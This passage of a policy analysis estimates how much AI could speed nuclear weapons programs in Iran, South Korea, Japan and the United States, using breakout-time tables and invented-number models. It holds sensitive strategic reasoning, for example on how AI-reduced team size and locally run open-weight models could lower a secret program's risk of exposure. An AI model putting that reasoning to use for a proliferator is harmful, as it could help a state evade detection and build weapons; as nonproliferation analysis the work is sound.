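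This calculation is crude, since some work surely continued during the freeze and Kim Il Sung might not have chosen to test. A 19% time saving is also a lot for a program that spent much of its time building and repairing facilities. But the calculation shows how a modest gain in speed can matter a great deal to a first-time seeker racing to finish before a deal, a strike or a war. This applies only to programs that would have succeeded if left alone, which was true of North Korea's but not Libya's. AI would help most first-time seekers less than it could help North Korea today.

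## Iran: a capable program under attack and inspection

Among states that have sought a bomb and don't have one, Iran has come closest in recent years, so it is the first-time seeker most likely to gain a lot from AI. It makes and runs its own centrifuges, which Libya never managed, and it has enriched uranium to near weapons grade, a material Iraq had almost none of. But Israel and the United States have bombed it in two campaigns, and Israel has killed many of its scientists. US intelligence also assessed, up to 2025, that Iran's leaders had never restarted the weapons work they stopped in 2003.

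### What Iran had mastered by June 2025

Iran started with technology from the Khan network and turned it into an industry of its own. In 2015 it accepted limits on enrichment in a deal with the United States and other powers. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA. Weapons normally use about 90%, but going from 60% to 90% takes far less work than reaching 60%. With further enrichment, the stockpile would be enough for up to ten weapons.

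Iran's engineers also learned things from running the machines that no agreement could undo. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the most useful public summary of official estimates, reports that the deal originally kept Iran at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It also cites State Department officials who later said that returning to the deal would no longer restore the full year, because Iran had gained experience with better centrifuges.

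Iran had made much less progress on the weapon itself. US officials and the IAEA think it had a program to develop a warhead for its Shahab-3 missile and halted it in late 2003. IAEA reports indicate that Iran still has no viable weapon design or suitable detonation system, and it may lack experience in producing uranium metal. Before the 2015 deal, the US government judged that Iran had not mastered all the technologies it would need.

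Iran may have done some further work since. In early 2024 American intelligence agencies said that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed for a testable device, but their later assessments left that sentence out. The omission is weak evidence, because the agencies may just have become less certain. In October 2024 Israel reportedly destroyed a building at the Parchin military complex where scientists could have been doing secret weapons research, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran’s Nuclear and Missile Capabilities?* But IAEA director Rafael Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency had seen no sign of an organized weapons program as of June 2025.

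### Two rounds of strikes

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined in. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. On February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran and the United States agreed to a temporary ceasefire in April, but clashes continued at a lower level into the autumn.

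The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran’s Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) notes that one U.S. national strategy document says the 2025 strikes "significantly degraded" Iran's nuclear program, while another says they "obliterated" it. The first description is more believable, given that the U.S. government went to war eight months after the strikes partly to stop Iran from getting a bomb. The effect of the 2026 strikes on nuclear sites is even less clear. In early March, the IAEA saw damage at the entrances to the Natanz enrichment plant in satellite images, but none to facilities that held nuclear material.

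The enriched uranium probably survived. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that it was under the rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, thinks that 265 to 287 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% may be buried at Isfahan, with as much as 80 kg at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) says that American intelligence agencies reportedly believe Iranian staff can still reach the Isfahan stockpile. US and Iranian officials both said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment.

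Since the June 2025 strikes, inspectors have visited only one Iranian site, the Bushehr power station. On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to a confidential report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (November 13, 2026).

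The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported that Iran told the IAEA it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening more attacks. Three days later, a deputy foreign minister said that inspectors would stay out of the damaged sites until the war ended for good. On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling," according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* finds no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap in inspections to move toward a weapon. That is only mildly reassuring, because inspectors would normally find such evidence.

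Iran's intentions are also harder to read than before the war. In a June 2026 memorandum with the United States, Iran repeated that it would not develop nuclear weapons. But The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* cites a report that US intelligence agencies think the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, wants a bomb more than his father did. Intelligence agencies now have trouble establishing both how far Iran has progressed on each part of a weapon and what its leaders intend. Levite and Dalton explain in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* that agencies watching such a state must establish both.

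### How much the scientists' deaths matter

Israel killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, according to press reports cited in Agahi's *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* (2026). In July 2026, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told graduating air force pilots that Israel had killed 20 Iranian nuclear experts in the past year, according to Yicai's *以总理称杀死伊朗20名核专家* (2026). His figure covers a longer period, and he did not explain whom he counted as an expert.

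These deaths followed a slower campaign in which assassins killed five Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2020. Iran blamed Israel, which neither confirmed nor denied responsibility. Fereydoon Abbasi survived a car bomb in 2010, later ran Iran's atomic energy organization, and died in the strikes of June 2025.

Israel's ambassador to France argued that losing so many senior people would seriously damage Iran's ability to rebuild. Nuclear experts replied that Iran has other scientists who can do the work, although replacing the most experienced would take time. Agahi mostly agrees with the experts, arguing that killings may slow a program but leave in place the system that trained the scientists. Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear industry will survive war and strikes* (2026) makes a similar case, but Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster and would be unlikely to admit lasting harm.

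The best-known example on this side is the November 2020 assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the alleged head of Iran's weapons program. Iran's parliament responded with a law that required enrichment to 20%, more use of advanced centrifuges and less IAEA monitoring if sanctions stayed in place. Within a few years Iran had its stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%.

This is good evidence that assassinations can provoke a government, but it does little to show that Fakhrizadeh's knowledge was easy to replace. Iran's progress after 2020 was in enrichment, which relies on a large workforce and had never depended on him in particular. If his death set Iran back, it would have been in weapons work, which outsiders can see much less of and which Iran may not have been pursuing.

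Weapons work is also where individuals are likely to matter most, because few people have done it. A scientist who was 35 when the program stopped in 2003 was 57 in 2025. The program's veterans had those 22 years to teach others, but could give them only limited practice while it was not running.

The effect depends on how widely each skill is shared. Suppose a hypothetical program loses 20 of its 100 senior specialists at random. The chance of losing a skill is 20% if one person has it, about 4% if two do, and under 1% if three do. A program with 50 skills that each depend on a single person would lose about ten of them. Israel does not choose its targets at random, so the real losses could be worse.

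Killings can also damage a program's management. Survivors have to hide, move and work in smaller groups, and have reason to suspect one another. In late 2026 the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program, and Iran complained to the IAEA about the offer. A program that responds by keeping its teams apart will have some of the trouble Iraq's did, when barriers between teams kept anyone from seeing that the main method was failing.

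### Whether AI could preserve or replace what they knew

AI could preserve some of the scientists' knowledge if the program recorded it before they died. A model can search old reports, connect results from different teams and explain a predecessor's calculations to a newcomer.

Iran has a particular reason to be wary of collecting everything in one place for a model, because in 2018 Israeli agents stole a large part of its old weapons program's archive from a warehouse in Tehran.

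AI may help Iran more in replacing scientists than in preserving what they knew. In Anthropic's small crop-protection trial, generalists using AI nearly matched specialists on paper. Iran has many trained physicists and engineers, so after a specialist's death it could plausibly use AI to move people in from a neighboring field. A good generalist might then take months instead of years to produce useful analysis.

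A replacement would still need practice to recognize when an experiment is going well. AI is even less of a substitute for a leader who could settle disputes and get government funding.

Losing teachers also damages the program more gradually. Several of the scientists who died in June 2025 taught at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran, and one of them headed its nuclear engineering department. AI tutoring could probably replace only part of their teaching.

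After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States funded civilian research jobs for former weapons scientists so that poverty would not push them to sell their knowledge. This policy treated experienced people as the scarce part of a weapons program. Agahi recommends learning from that approach today. The policy would protect against very little if AI could fully replace such people. Current models make it slightly less effective at most, because they are weakest at the practical experience that would lead a foreign program to hire experienced scientists.

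### Material and weaponization take different amounts of time

Estimates of Iran's "breakout" time often cause confusion because they measure different things. Many cover only the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A usable weapon also requires weaponization, which Iran could work on at the same time. The Congressional Research Service collects official estimates for both.

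| Date of estimate | Uranium for one weapon | Weaponization |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, under the nuclear deal | At least 1 year | About 1 year |
| March and April 2022 | As little as 1 week | About 1 year |
| March 2023 | No new estimate | "Several months" |
| May 2025 | Probably under 1 week | No new estimate |
| Late 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

The estimate of several months came from General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, who did not explain his assumptions. The one-year estimate from 2022 is more informative because a State Department official said it allowed for gaps in Iran's knowledge and for the fastest reasonable way to fill them. Both estimates start from a decision to build a bomb, which Iran's leader had not made, so neither is a forecast of when Iran would have one.

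If uranium enrichment and weaponization run in parallel, the slower one determines when Iran could finish a bomb. In 2015 the two would have taken about the same time. By 2022 enriching enough uranium for a bomb would have taken a week and weaponization a year, so nearly all of the delay was in weaponization.

AI could do very little to shorten uranium enrichment. The centrifuges set the pace, and even a large improvement could not have saved more than a few days out of a week. Weaponization involves more analysis and planning, and the official estimate implies that Iran would have spent part of the year filling gaps in its knowledge. It would have spent the rest making and testing parts, which AI speeds up much less.

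Nobody outside Iran knows how much of the year would have gone to analysis and planning. Suppose a third of it did, and AI tripled the speed of that work. By the critical-path formula, 12 months would become about 9.3. AI would have saved less time if Iran could already have done the work faster alone. If Milley's "several months" meant five, the saving under the same assumptions would be only about one month.

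Because of the strikes, producing weapons-grade material would now probably take Iran longer than weaponization. Iran would first have to dig out its uranium, or make more, and get an enrichment plant running. If that took 18 months, cutting weaponization from 12 months to nine would not produce a bomb any sooner. AI would have to speed up the rebuilding, which involves less desk work. If a tenth of the 18 months were desk work and AI tripled its speed, Iran would save about five weeks.

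How much AI could help Iran therefore depends partly on the missing enrichment plant at Isfahan. If the plant works and Iran can reach its stockpile, enriching enough uranium for a weapon might again take weeks, and any time saved on weaponization would bring a bomb that much sooner. If the plant is destroyed or empty, Iran would still be waiting for uranium, and most of the time saved would make no difference. The IAEA's report leaves both possibilities open.

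### When a saved month counts

When a country's enemies are willing to bomb its nuclear program, working faster helps only if the country finishes before they discover the work and attack. Suppose a secret effort would take Iran 12 months, and AI cut this to nine. The time saved would not help if Israel discovered the effort in the fifth month and bombed it in the sixth. But if Israel discovered it in the ninth month and bombed it in the tenth, Iran would already have finished, which it could not have done without AI.

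Nobody knows in advance when enemies will discover the work, so a better estimate of the value of saved time assumes a constant monthly risk, *h*, that they detect and stop it. The chance of finishing a project that takes *T* months is then (1 − *h*)^*T*. The risks below are invented.

| Monthly risk of detection and attack | Chance of finishing in 12 months | Chance of finishing in 9 months | Gain |
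|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78% | 83% | 5 points |
| 5% | 54% | 63% | 9 points |
| 15% | 14% | 23% | 9 points |
| 30% | 1% | 4% | 3 points |

Saving time helps a program most when it faces a moderate risk of being stopped, because a program at little risk would probably finish anyway, and one under very close watch is likely to fail even if it works faster.

Using AI could also change the monthly risk. An increase from 5% to 6.6% would cancel the benefit of finishing three months early. The risk could rise if Iran sent revealing questions to a foreign company's model, or if faster analysis led it to place more equipment orders at once. Running an open-weight model on its own computers would avoid the first problem and might even lower the risk, since a small group at computers is harder to notice than a large one that travels and holds meetings.

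Iran's risk of detection is hard to judge. Before the war, American and IAEA officials were confident that they could detect an attempt to produce a bomb, even at secret sites. Inspectors have since lost access, which makes some activity easier to hide. But the 2025 strikes showed that Israel could find many scientists, and the Isfahan stockpile is under constant surveillance. Israel and the United States can also use AI to search satellite images and intercepted messages, so faster detection could offset some of the time AI saves Iran.

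They have also become much quicker to act on what they find. The reported strike at Parchin in 2024 suggests that Israel may attack a building because it suspects research there, long before a bomb is close. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz. A program has less time to finish if its enemies strike on early signs instead of waiting for proof.

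All this assumes that Iran would be safer once it had a bomb. A single untested weapon might not stop an attack, and might provoke a larger one. North Korea could threaten Seoul with artillery before it had nuclear weapons, while Iran's missiles and allies failed to prevent two campaigns against it. If Iran needed several weapons to be safe, it would have to survive longer while building them, and the months AI saved on the first one would matter less.

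### Whether mid-level programs gain most

Mid-level programs arguably gain most from AI because, unlike weak programs, they have enough skilled people to use good advice, and they still have gaps that very strong programs have already closed.

In a simple model, a program's existing skill is *s*, from 0 to 1, and its gaps are 1 − *s*. If its ability to use advice is proportional to its skill, the gain from AI is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*). This product is 0.09 for a weak program with a skill of 0.1, 0.25 for one at 0.5, and 0.09 for a strong one at 0.9.

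The model does not prove the claim, because the peak in the middle follows from the assumption about who can use advice. If AI models become easier to use well, the peak moves toward weaker programs. For example, if the ability to use advice grows with the square root of skill, the largest gain comes at a skill of one third. If using advice requires much more skill, and the ability grows with the square, the peak moves up to two thirds. The model also measures only the gain in skill, not the gain in the chance of getting a weapon.

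Trials of individuals do not settle whether states with mid-level capability would gain most from AI. In customer service, the weakest workers gained most, while among Kenyan entrepreneurs the strongest seemed to gain and the weakest lost. Neither study found the largest gains in a middle group. But the participants in any one trial are much more alike than Libya and the United States are, so gains could peak in the middle among states without doing so among individuals in a trial.

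Iran in early 2025 fits the argument well because it had capable engineers, needed a week to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and had known gaps in weaponization. If its leader had ordered a bomb then, AI could perhaps have cut a few months from a year-long effort, and its engineers could have used the advice. Neither Libya nor Iraq was ever as well placed to benefit.

There is no public evidence that Iran has used AI in nuclear work, but its record elsewhere suggests that it can. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* concludes that AI almost certainly made Iran's cyber, propaganda and military operations faster and more effective in the first half of 2026. The security company also thinks that Iran's strength came from methods it already had, as the argument for mid-level programs would predict. But writing propaganda and hacking networks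 are much closer to ordinary office work than building a weapon is, so Iran's success with them is weak evidence of how much AI would help its nuclear program.

Yet even in early 2025, Iran's leader had not decided to build a weapon, so a lack of skill was not what held the program back. Iran's position on building one may be changing, but since the strikes the main obstacles have been nuclear material and the risk of exposure. Iran's gaps in knowledge have probably widened since the killings, so it has more use for advice, but it has fewer working facilities in which to apply it.

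*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) points out that Iran's program was vulnerable to disruption because Iran did not yet have a bomb. A state with nuclear weapons can threaten to use them if attacked, and a program far from a weapon worries its enemies less. A capable program just short of a bomb has neither protection, so the states best able to use AI's advice may also be the most likely to be attacked.

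The claim therefore holds best for a mid-level program that has decided to build a weapon, has the material within reach and can expect to work undisturbed for about a year. Iran had the material within reach before June 2025 and may have decided to build a weapon by now, but it has never clearly met all three conditions at once. A lasting peace that left its uranium in place and kept inspectors out would bring Iran closer to meeting them, and AI would then help it more than at any time since the bombing began.

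## South Korea and Japan: states that could build a bomb and have not

South Korea and Japan are latent states, meaning they have no nuclear weapons but have long had the science and industry to build them. They are much richer than Iran and, unlike Iran, are not being bombed. Both are within range of North Korea's missiles and have reason to fear China, but they have relied on extended deterrence, the United States' promise to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

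Policymakers in Washington worry more about countries like these than they used to. The Belfer Center's *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy*, a bipartisan US task force report, concludes that apart from Iran, the states most likely to seek a bomb soon are US allies or security partners. If AI mainly helps states that already have good engineers and factories, it would help these allies most.

### What each country has and lacks

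South Korea has one of the world's strongest reactor industries. It built four large reactors in the United Arab Emirates. Park (2026), in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*, reports that Washington sees Korean companies as almost essential to its own nuclear expansion. South Korea also makes advanced memory chips and ballistic missiles. But it has no plant to enrich uranium or to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, which is called reprocessing.

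Japan has a uranium enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan. It owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France, which reprocessed Japanese fuel for many years. The roughly nine tonnes inside Japan would be enough for about a thousand weapons by the IAEA's rule of thumb.

| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | About 26 | 33, roughly half of them back in use since the 2011 Fukushima accident |
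| Enrichment plant | None | One, for civilian fuel |
| Reprocessing plant | None | One, decades behind schedule |
| Separated plutonium | No stockpile | About 44 tonnes, a fifth of it in Japan |
| Rockets and missiles | Its own ballistic missiles | Space rockets, but no long-range ballistic missiles |
| Past weapons work | A secret program in the 1970s, which the United States pressed it to stop | Studies and early research |

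Neither country has made a nuclear weapon, so both lack people with practical experience of weaponization, though they have many specialists in related fields, including materials science, precision machining and high-performance computing.

### How long a first weapon would take

Published estimates range from almost no time to five years.

| Country | Who made the estimate | Time | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
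| Japan | US Vice President Joe Biden, 2016 | "Virtually overnight" | Going nuclear, not defined further |
| Japan | An internal government study, 2006, reported by the newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* | 3 to 5 years | A prototype small warhead |
| South Korea | Suh Kune-yull, a nuclear engineer at Seoul National University, 2017 | 6 months | Weapons, if the country pooled its resources |
| South Korea | President Yoon Suk Yeol, 2023 | Within a year | Having nuclear weapons |

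The short estimates of how long it would take to build a bomb came from people with a reason to make it sound quick. Biden was describing how he had urged China's president to restrain North Korea, and Yoon was answering questions about whether his country could defend itself.

The Japanese study is more useful because it estimated what the work would involve. It put the cost at 200 to 300 billion yen and the staff at several hundred engineers. It also assumed that Japan could not simply use its civilian plants to make suitable material and would need new facilities. That assumption probably explains much of the difference between its time estimate and the shorter ones.

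Politicians' estimate that a bomb would take six months is hard to believe for South Korea, which has no plant to make fissile material and would have to obtain some first. The United States needed about three years during the Second World War, and no country has been faster. Modern industry would help, but a year or two for Japan and somewhat longer for South Korea seem more plausible than the politicians' figures.

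### Seoul's nuclear debate and its talks with Washington

South Koreans openly discuss building a bomb. In a Chicago Council survey published in 2022, 71% favored having their own nuclear weapons. Support is lower among the officials, scholars and business leaders who would have to deal with the consequences. Only about a third of them were in favor in a 2024 survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

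The South Korean government is negotiating for American consent to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, which it needs under the two countries' civil nuclear pact, the 123 agreement. This consent could matter a great deal later. Kim (2026) recalls in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case* that Seoul had earlier asked for advance consent and failed to get it. But in November 2025, the United States promised in a joint statement to support nuclear-powered submarines and a path toward civilian enrichment and reprocessing. The same statement covered tariff cuts and $350 billion of South Korean investment.

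Formal negotiations opened in Seoul in June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines as Seoul steps up peninsula defense*) but soon stalled. Ji (2026), in *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*, reports that the president's security office blames the stall on delays in the investment projects, and that the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections may make the deal even harder to carry out. In late October an American official said that enrichment and reprocessing would need further discussion under the 123 agreement.

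The US offer to Saudi Arabia has added to the frustration. In July 2026 the two countries signed a nuclear agreement that could allow enrichment in Saudi Arabia after a two-year study, although President Trump said the next day that Saudi Arabia must first normalize relations with Israel. *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (Korea Times, 2026) demanded similar treatment for South Korea.

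South Korea wants fuel plants for good civilian reasons, since it depends on nuclear power and has a lot of used fuel to deal with. But talk of weapons makes that case harder to believe. Eliot Kang, a former American nonproliferation official, warned that such talk could complicate the negotiations (Lee, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). South Korea therefore has a reason to show restraint if it wants civilian technology.

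### What Japan is reconsidering

Under its Three Non-Nuclear Principles, Japan has pledged since 1967 not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. The government plans to revise its three main security documents by the end of 2026. According to a Japanese newspaper report relayed in Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that the government still upheld the principles but that their wording in those documents was open to discussion.

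Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) reports that the government is considering an exception to the third principle. The exception would build on a foreign minister's 2010 statement that a government might have to let an American ship carrying nuclear weapons make a temporary port call if Japan's security depended on it. This change is narrower than some of the alarm suggests, because it would tie Japan more closely to American weapons without committing it to build its own.

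Other changes could still make a later decision easier. *Japan defense chief renews calls for debate on reviewing non-nuclear principles* (2026), from the Chinese state agency Xinhua, describes the defense minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, supporting discussion of nuclear-powered submarines. Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026) cites an *Asahi Shimbun* report that the government may drop a mention of the principles from its rules on arms exports. China has an interest in making Japan look dangerous, but Xinhua was relaying Japanese reporting in both cases.

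### What holds both countries back

The alliance with the United States reduces each country's need for a bomb and gives it more to lose by building one. South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, secretly pursued a weapon in the 1970s, but he gave up a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant after American officials threatened the whole relationship. Such a threat would still be serious because the United States keeps tens of thousands of troops in each country. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence next week* (2026) reports that Seoul and Washington were about to meet again on how to deter North Korea.

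Both countries have also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A member can leave with three months' notice but would still be bound by its supply agreements. South Korea gets about 30% of its electricity from reactors that run on imported uranium, which foreign suppliers sell for peaceful use only. Its exports equal roughly 40% of its economy, so sanctions would hurt it far more than they hurt North Korea.

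Inspections are the other obstacle. The IAEA has its own laboratory at Japan's Rokkasho plant, and both countries accept the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Preparing its first declaration under the protocol led South Korea to disclose the best-known breach of the rules by either country. In August 2004, it told the IAEA that scientists at a government institute had secretly enriched uranium in 2000. They made only about 0.2 grams, most of it far below weapons grade, though some reached 77%. South Korea also admitted that researchers had separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982.

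The government said it had not known about the enrichment. In November 2004 the IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the UN Security Council, because the amounts were tiny and inspectors found no sign that the work had continued. The case shows that South Korean scientists could do sensitive work with little help, and that inspectors could miss it for years. It also suggests that such work was far from producing a weapon, and making a few milligrams at a time in a laboratory is much easier to hide than making enough for a bomb.

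A South Korean or Japanese government that wanted a weapon would have to worry about the American reaction, the harm to its trade and its neighbors' response before it worried about the physics. The Belfer Center's task force warns that if South Korea rushed to build a bomb, North Korea and China might respond with sabotage or military strikes. The task force found no public evidence that Seoul had decided to try.

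### How much faster a sprint could be

Still, AI is unusually well suited to filling these countries' technical gap. They have thousands of capable scientists but almost nobody who has worked on weapons, and early evidence suggests that AI is good at helping well-trained people work in a neighboring field. The task force also thinks AI and other new tools have already lowered some technical and knowledge barriers, which could make building a weapon easier, faster and cheaper.

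How much time AI would save depends on whether the country already has fissile material. Suppose, using invented numbers, that weaponization takes either country 12 months, a third of it desk work, and that AI triples the speed of desk work. Suppose also that Japan could have material ready in three months, while South Korea would need 24 months to build a plant and produce material, with only a tenth of that time spent on desk work. The example assumes that each country works on weaponization while it prepares the material.

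| | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 12 months | 9.3 months | 2.7 months |
| South Korea | 24 months | 22.4 months | 1.6 months |
| South Korea with a civilian enrichment plant already running | 12 months | 9.3 months | 2.7 months |

Japan gains more from AI because weaponization is its slower step, while South Korea would still have to wait for fissile material even if it designed a weapon faster. In this example, a civilian enrichment plant would save South Korea a year, over seven times as much as AI alone. South Korea's fuel talks with Washington could therefore do far more than any AI model to shorten the time it would need to build a bomb, even if everyone involved wants the plant only to fuel power stations.

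Even these estimated savings may well be too large, because Japanese and Korean engineers already have excellent software and would solve most of the problems without AI. But neither country has experience with weaponization, and the first team to attempt it would make mistakes that a model might catch. A saving of a few months out of a year or two seems reasonable if the government has already decided to build a bomb.

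A country that uses AI throughout its civilian nuclear, aerospace and computing industries would gradually become able to build a bomb faster, perhaps without ever deciding to prepare for one. IAEA inspectors can measure a stock of plutonium, but they have no comparable way to measure how much time a country's software would save.

### Whether a smaller team could stay hidden

In open societies like South Korea and Japan, employees as well as foreign spies could expose a secret program. Some of the Japanese study's several hundred engineers might object to the work on moral grounds, confide in colleagues or family, or talk to a reporter. Japanese scientists have a long tradition of refusing military work, which the Science Council of Japan, the country's main scientific body, first endorsed in 1950. If a program needed fewer people, its leaders could choose more carefully among those who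 were willing.

Suppose a two-year project employs 400 people, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of exposing it in any month. Over 9,600 person-months, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.9999^9,600, or 38%. If AI replaces 100 of the analysts, that chance rises to 49%. The second row of the table adds a 5% monthly risk that inspectors or foreign intelligence discover the project by other means.

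| Invented case | 400 people | 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody exposes the project | 38% | 49% |
| Nobody exposes it and outsiders do not find it | 11% | 14% |

A smaller team helps keep a project secret when the main risk is that someone will talk, but it helps much less when the project also needs a plant or material under inspection. A smaller team would therefore be most useful for early paper studies and computer work, before anyone touched safeguarded material. South Korea's secret experiments in 2000 are a partial precedent, since a small group kept them quiet for about four years.

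The strongest supervised AI models belong mostly to American companies, so a team in Seoul or Tokyo that used one would leave records in the United States, whose reaction it would fear most.

Replacing analysts might even make a program less secret if the remaining staff were less careful with files, or if one person could copy the whole project at once. The calculation also treats each person's chance of talking as independent, but a government that suddenly reversed decades of policy might upset many of its experts together, and a leak from any of them would expose the program.

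### Whether cheaper weapons would change the decision

AI would have a much larger effect if it led a government to seek a bomb it would otherwise have done without. Lower program costs are unlikely to do that. The 2006 study's upper estimate of the program's cost, 300 billion yen, is only about 3% of Japan's current annual defense budget of roughly nine trillion yen. Sanctions that cost Japan 1% of its yearly economic output would cost about six trillion yen, 20 times as much as the program. Even if AI halved the program's cost, the saving would be very small compared with that loss.

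These figures cover only a prototype. A usable arsenal would also need secure bases, submarines or missiles, and people to operate them for decades, and AI would not make most of that cheap.

Saving time is a better argument than saving money. The United States has found it easier to stop an unfinished program than to reverse a finished one. It pressed South Korea to give up its program in the 1970s, but lifted most of its sanctions on India and Pakistan within about three years of their 1998 tests. A leader who expected Washington to accept a finished bomb might care a great deal about finishing one quickly. AI could make that gamble look better even if its real benefits were small, because leaders act on what they expect.

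This still requires a leader who wants to take the gamble. A South Korean president would be risking the alliance for a first weapon that might not deter North Korea, which already has dozens. Saving three months would be a minor consideration while the American guarantee was in place. If the guarantee had already collapsed, the president would have much less to lose, and the time saved might help settle an argument among advisers.

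### Whether capacity can replace a weapon

A country may also get some of the benefit of a bomb by being able to build one. Montgomery raises this possibility for 3D printing, citing a 2017 conference paper he wrote with the political scientist Tristan Volpe. They suggest that an advanced state might deter others more effectively by demonstrating strong manufacturing capacity while staying non-nuclear than by building a bomb. If the same is true of AI, better AI could make staying non-nuclear more attractive.

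Japanese politicians have made a similar argument about nuclear power. Shigeru Ishiba, who later became prime minister, said in 2011 that keeping commercial reactors would let Japan produce a warhead in a relatively short time, and that this ability served as a tacit deterrent.

Being able to build a bomb may not help much against an enemy, since Iran's ability to do so helped provoke attacks on it. Japan and South Korea can hold off on building one because American weapons protect them.

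The ability to build a bomb may work better for influencing an ally. In January 2023 President Yoon said that South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew. In April the United States agreed to consult Seoul more closely on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Washington had other reasons to reassure its ally, but Yoon's remark would have had little influence if South Korea had been unable to build the weapons.

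AI is a less obvious substitute for a weapon than reactors and fuel plants, which are visible and which inspectors can check. Volpe (2019), in *Dual-use Distinguishability*, argues that new technology reduces the risk of an arms race when it helps countries prove that their purposes are peaceful, and increases it when civilian and military work become harder to tell apart. A model that helps design turbines could also help with a weapon, and outsiders would see no difference. China might therefore become more suspicious of Japan without being more deterred.

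Both countries can offset this by being open in other ways. Montgomery, drawing on Volpe's article, lists accepting intrusive monitoring and depending on foreign suppliers among the ways a state can show its peaceful intentions. South Korea now does both. If it gained its own enrichment plant, it would depend less on foreign suppliers, and close inspection of the plant would become more important.

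### Small gains in many countries

Allison and Herzog assume in their forecasting model that about ten states have the option to build a bomb, so saving a few months could matter more than it seems to in one country. But even if all ten could build a bomb three months sooner, the number of states with one would not change unless some of them decided to build it.

The Belfer Center's task force thinks it plausible that three to five more states will seek nuclear weapons within a decade. If four do, and each has a 50% chance of succeeding, the expected number of new nuclear states is two. If AI raises each state's chance to 55%, the expected number rises to 2.2. If AI instead leaves their chances unchanged but leads a fifth state to try, it rises to 2.5. The second effect is larger in this example, though there is less evidence for it.

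South Korea's and Japan's decisions would also affect each other. A South Korean bomb would put pressure on Japan, and a loss of faith in American protection could push several allies toward a bomb at once. The task force thinks fears of such a cascade are probably overstated, because most states have little desire for a bomb and much to lose by building one. But if a cascade began, shorter timelines would give governments less time to stop it. American officials had years to talk Park Chung Hee out of his program. If their successors had only a year, losing a few months would matter much more.

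## The United States: a mature arsenal short of plant and experienced staff

The United States has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, its laboratories hold eight decades of classified records, and it employs people who can tell a good weapons calculation from a bad one. South Korea and Japan would have to create all of this. A program like the American one arguably stands to gain most from AI, because it has the most data to give a model and the best experts to check the answers. Experts surveyed by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation were split on how much advanced states would benefit.

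The United States doesn't need help designing a weapon that works. It stopped nuclear testing in 1992 and has since mostly refurbished old warheads by replacing aging parts. The NNSA oversees this work at three laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) and several factories. Many of its worst delays have come from trying to make things the country used to make routinely.

### Relearning how to make Fogbank

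Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. The plant that made it in the 1980s shut down in the 1990s, and workers later dismantled all of it except a small pilot facility. When the NNSA started refurbishing the W76 in 2000, it needed more Fogbank but no longer knew how to make it. In *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the program had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

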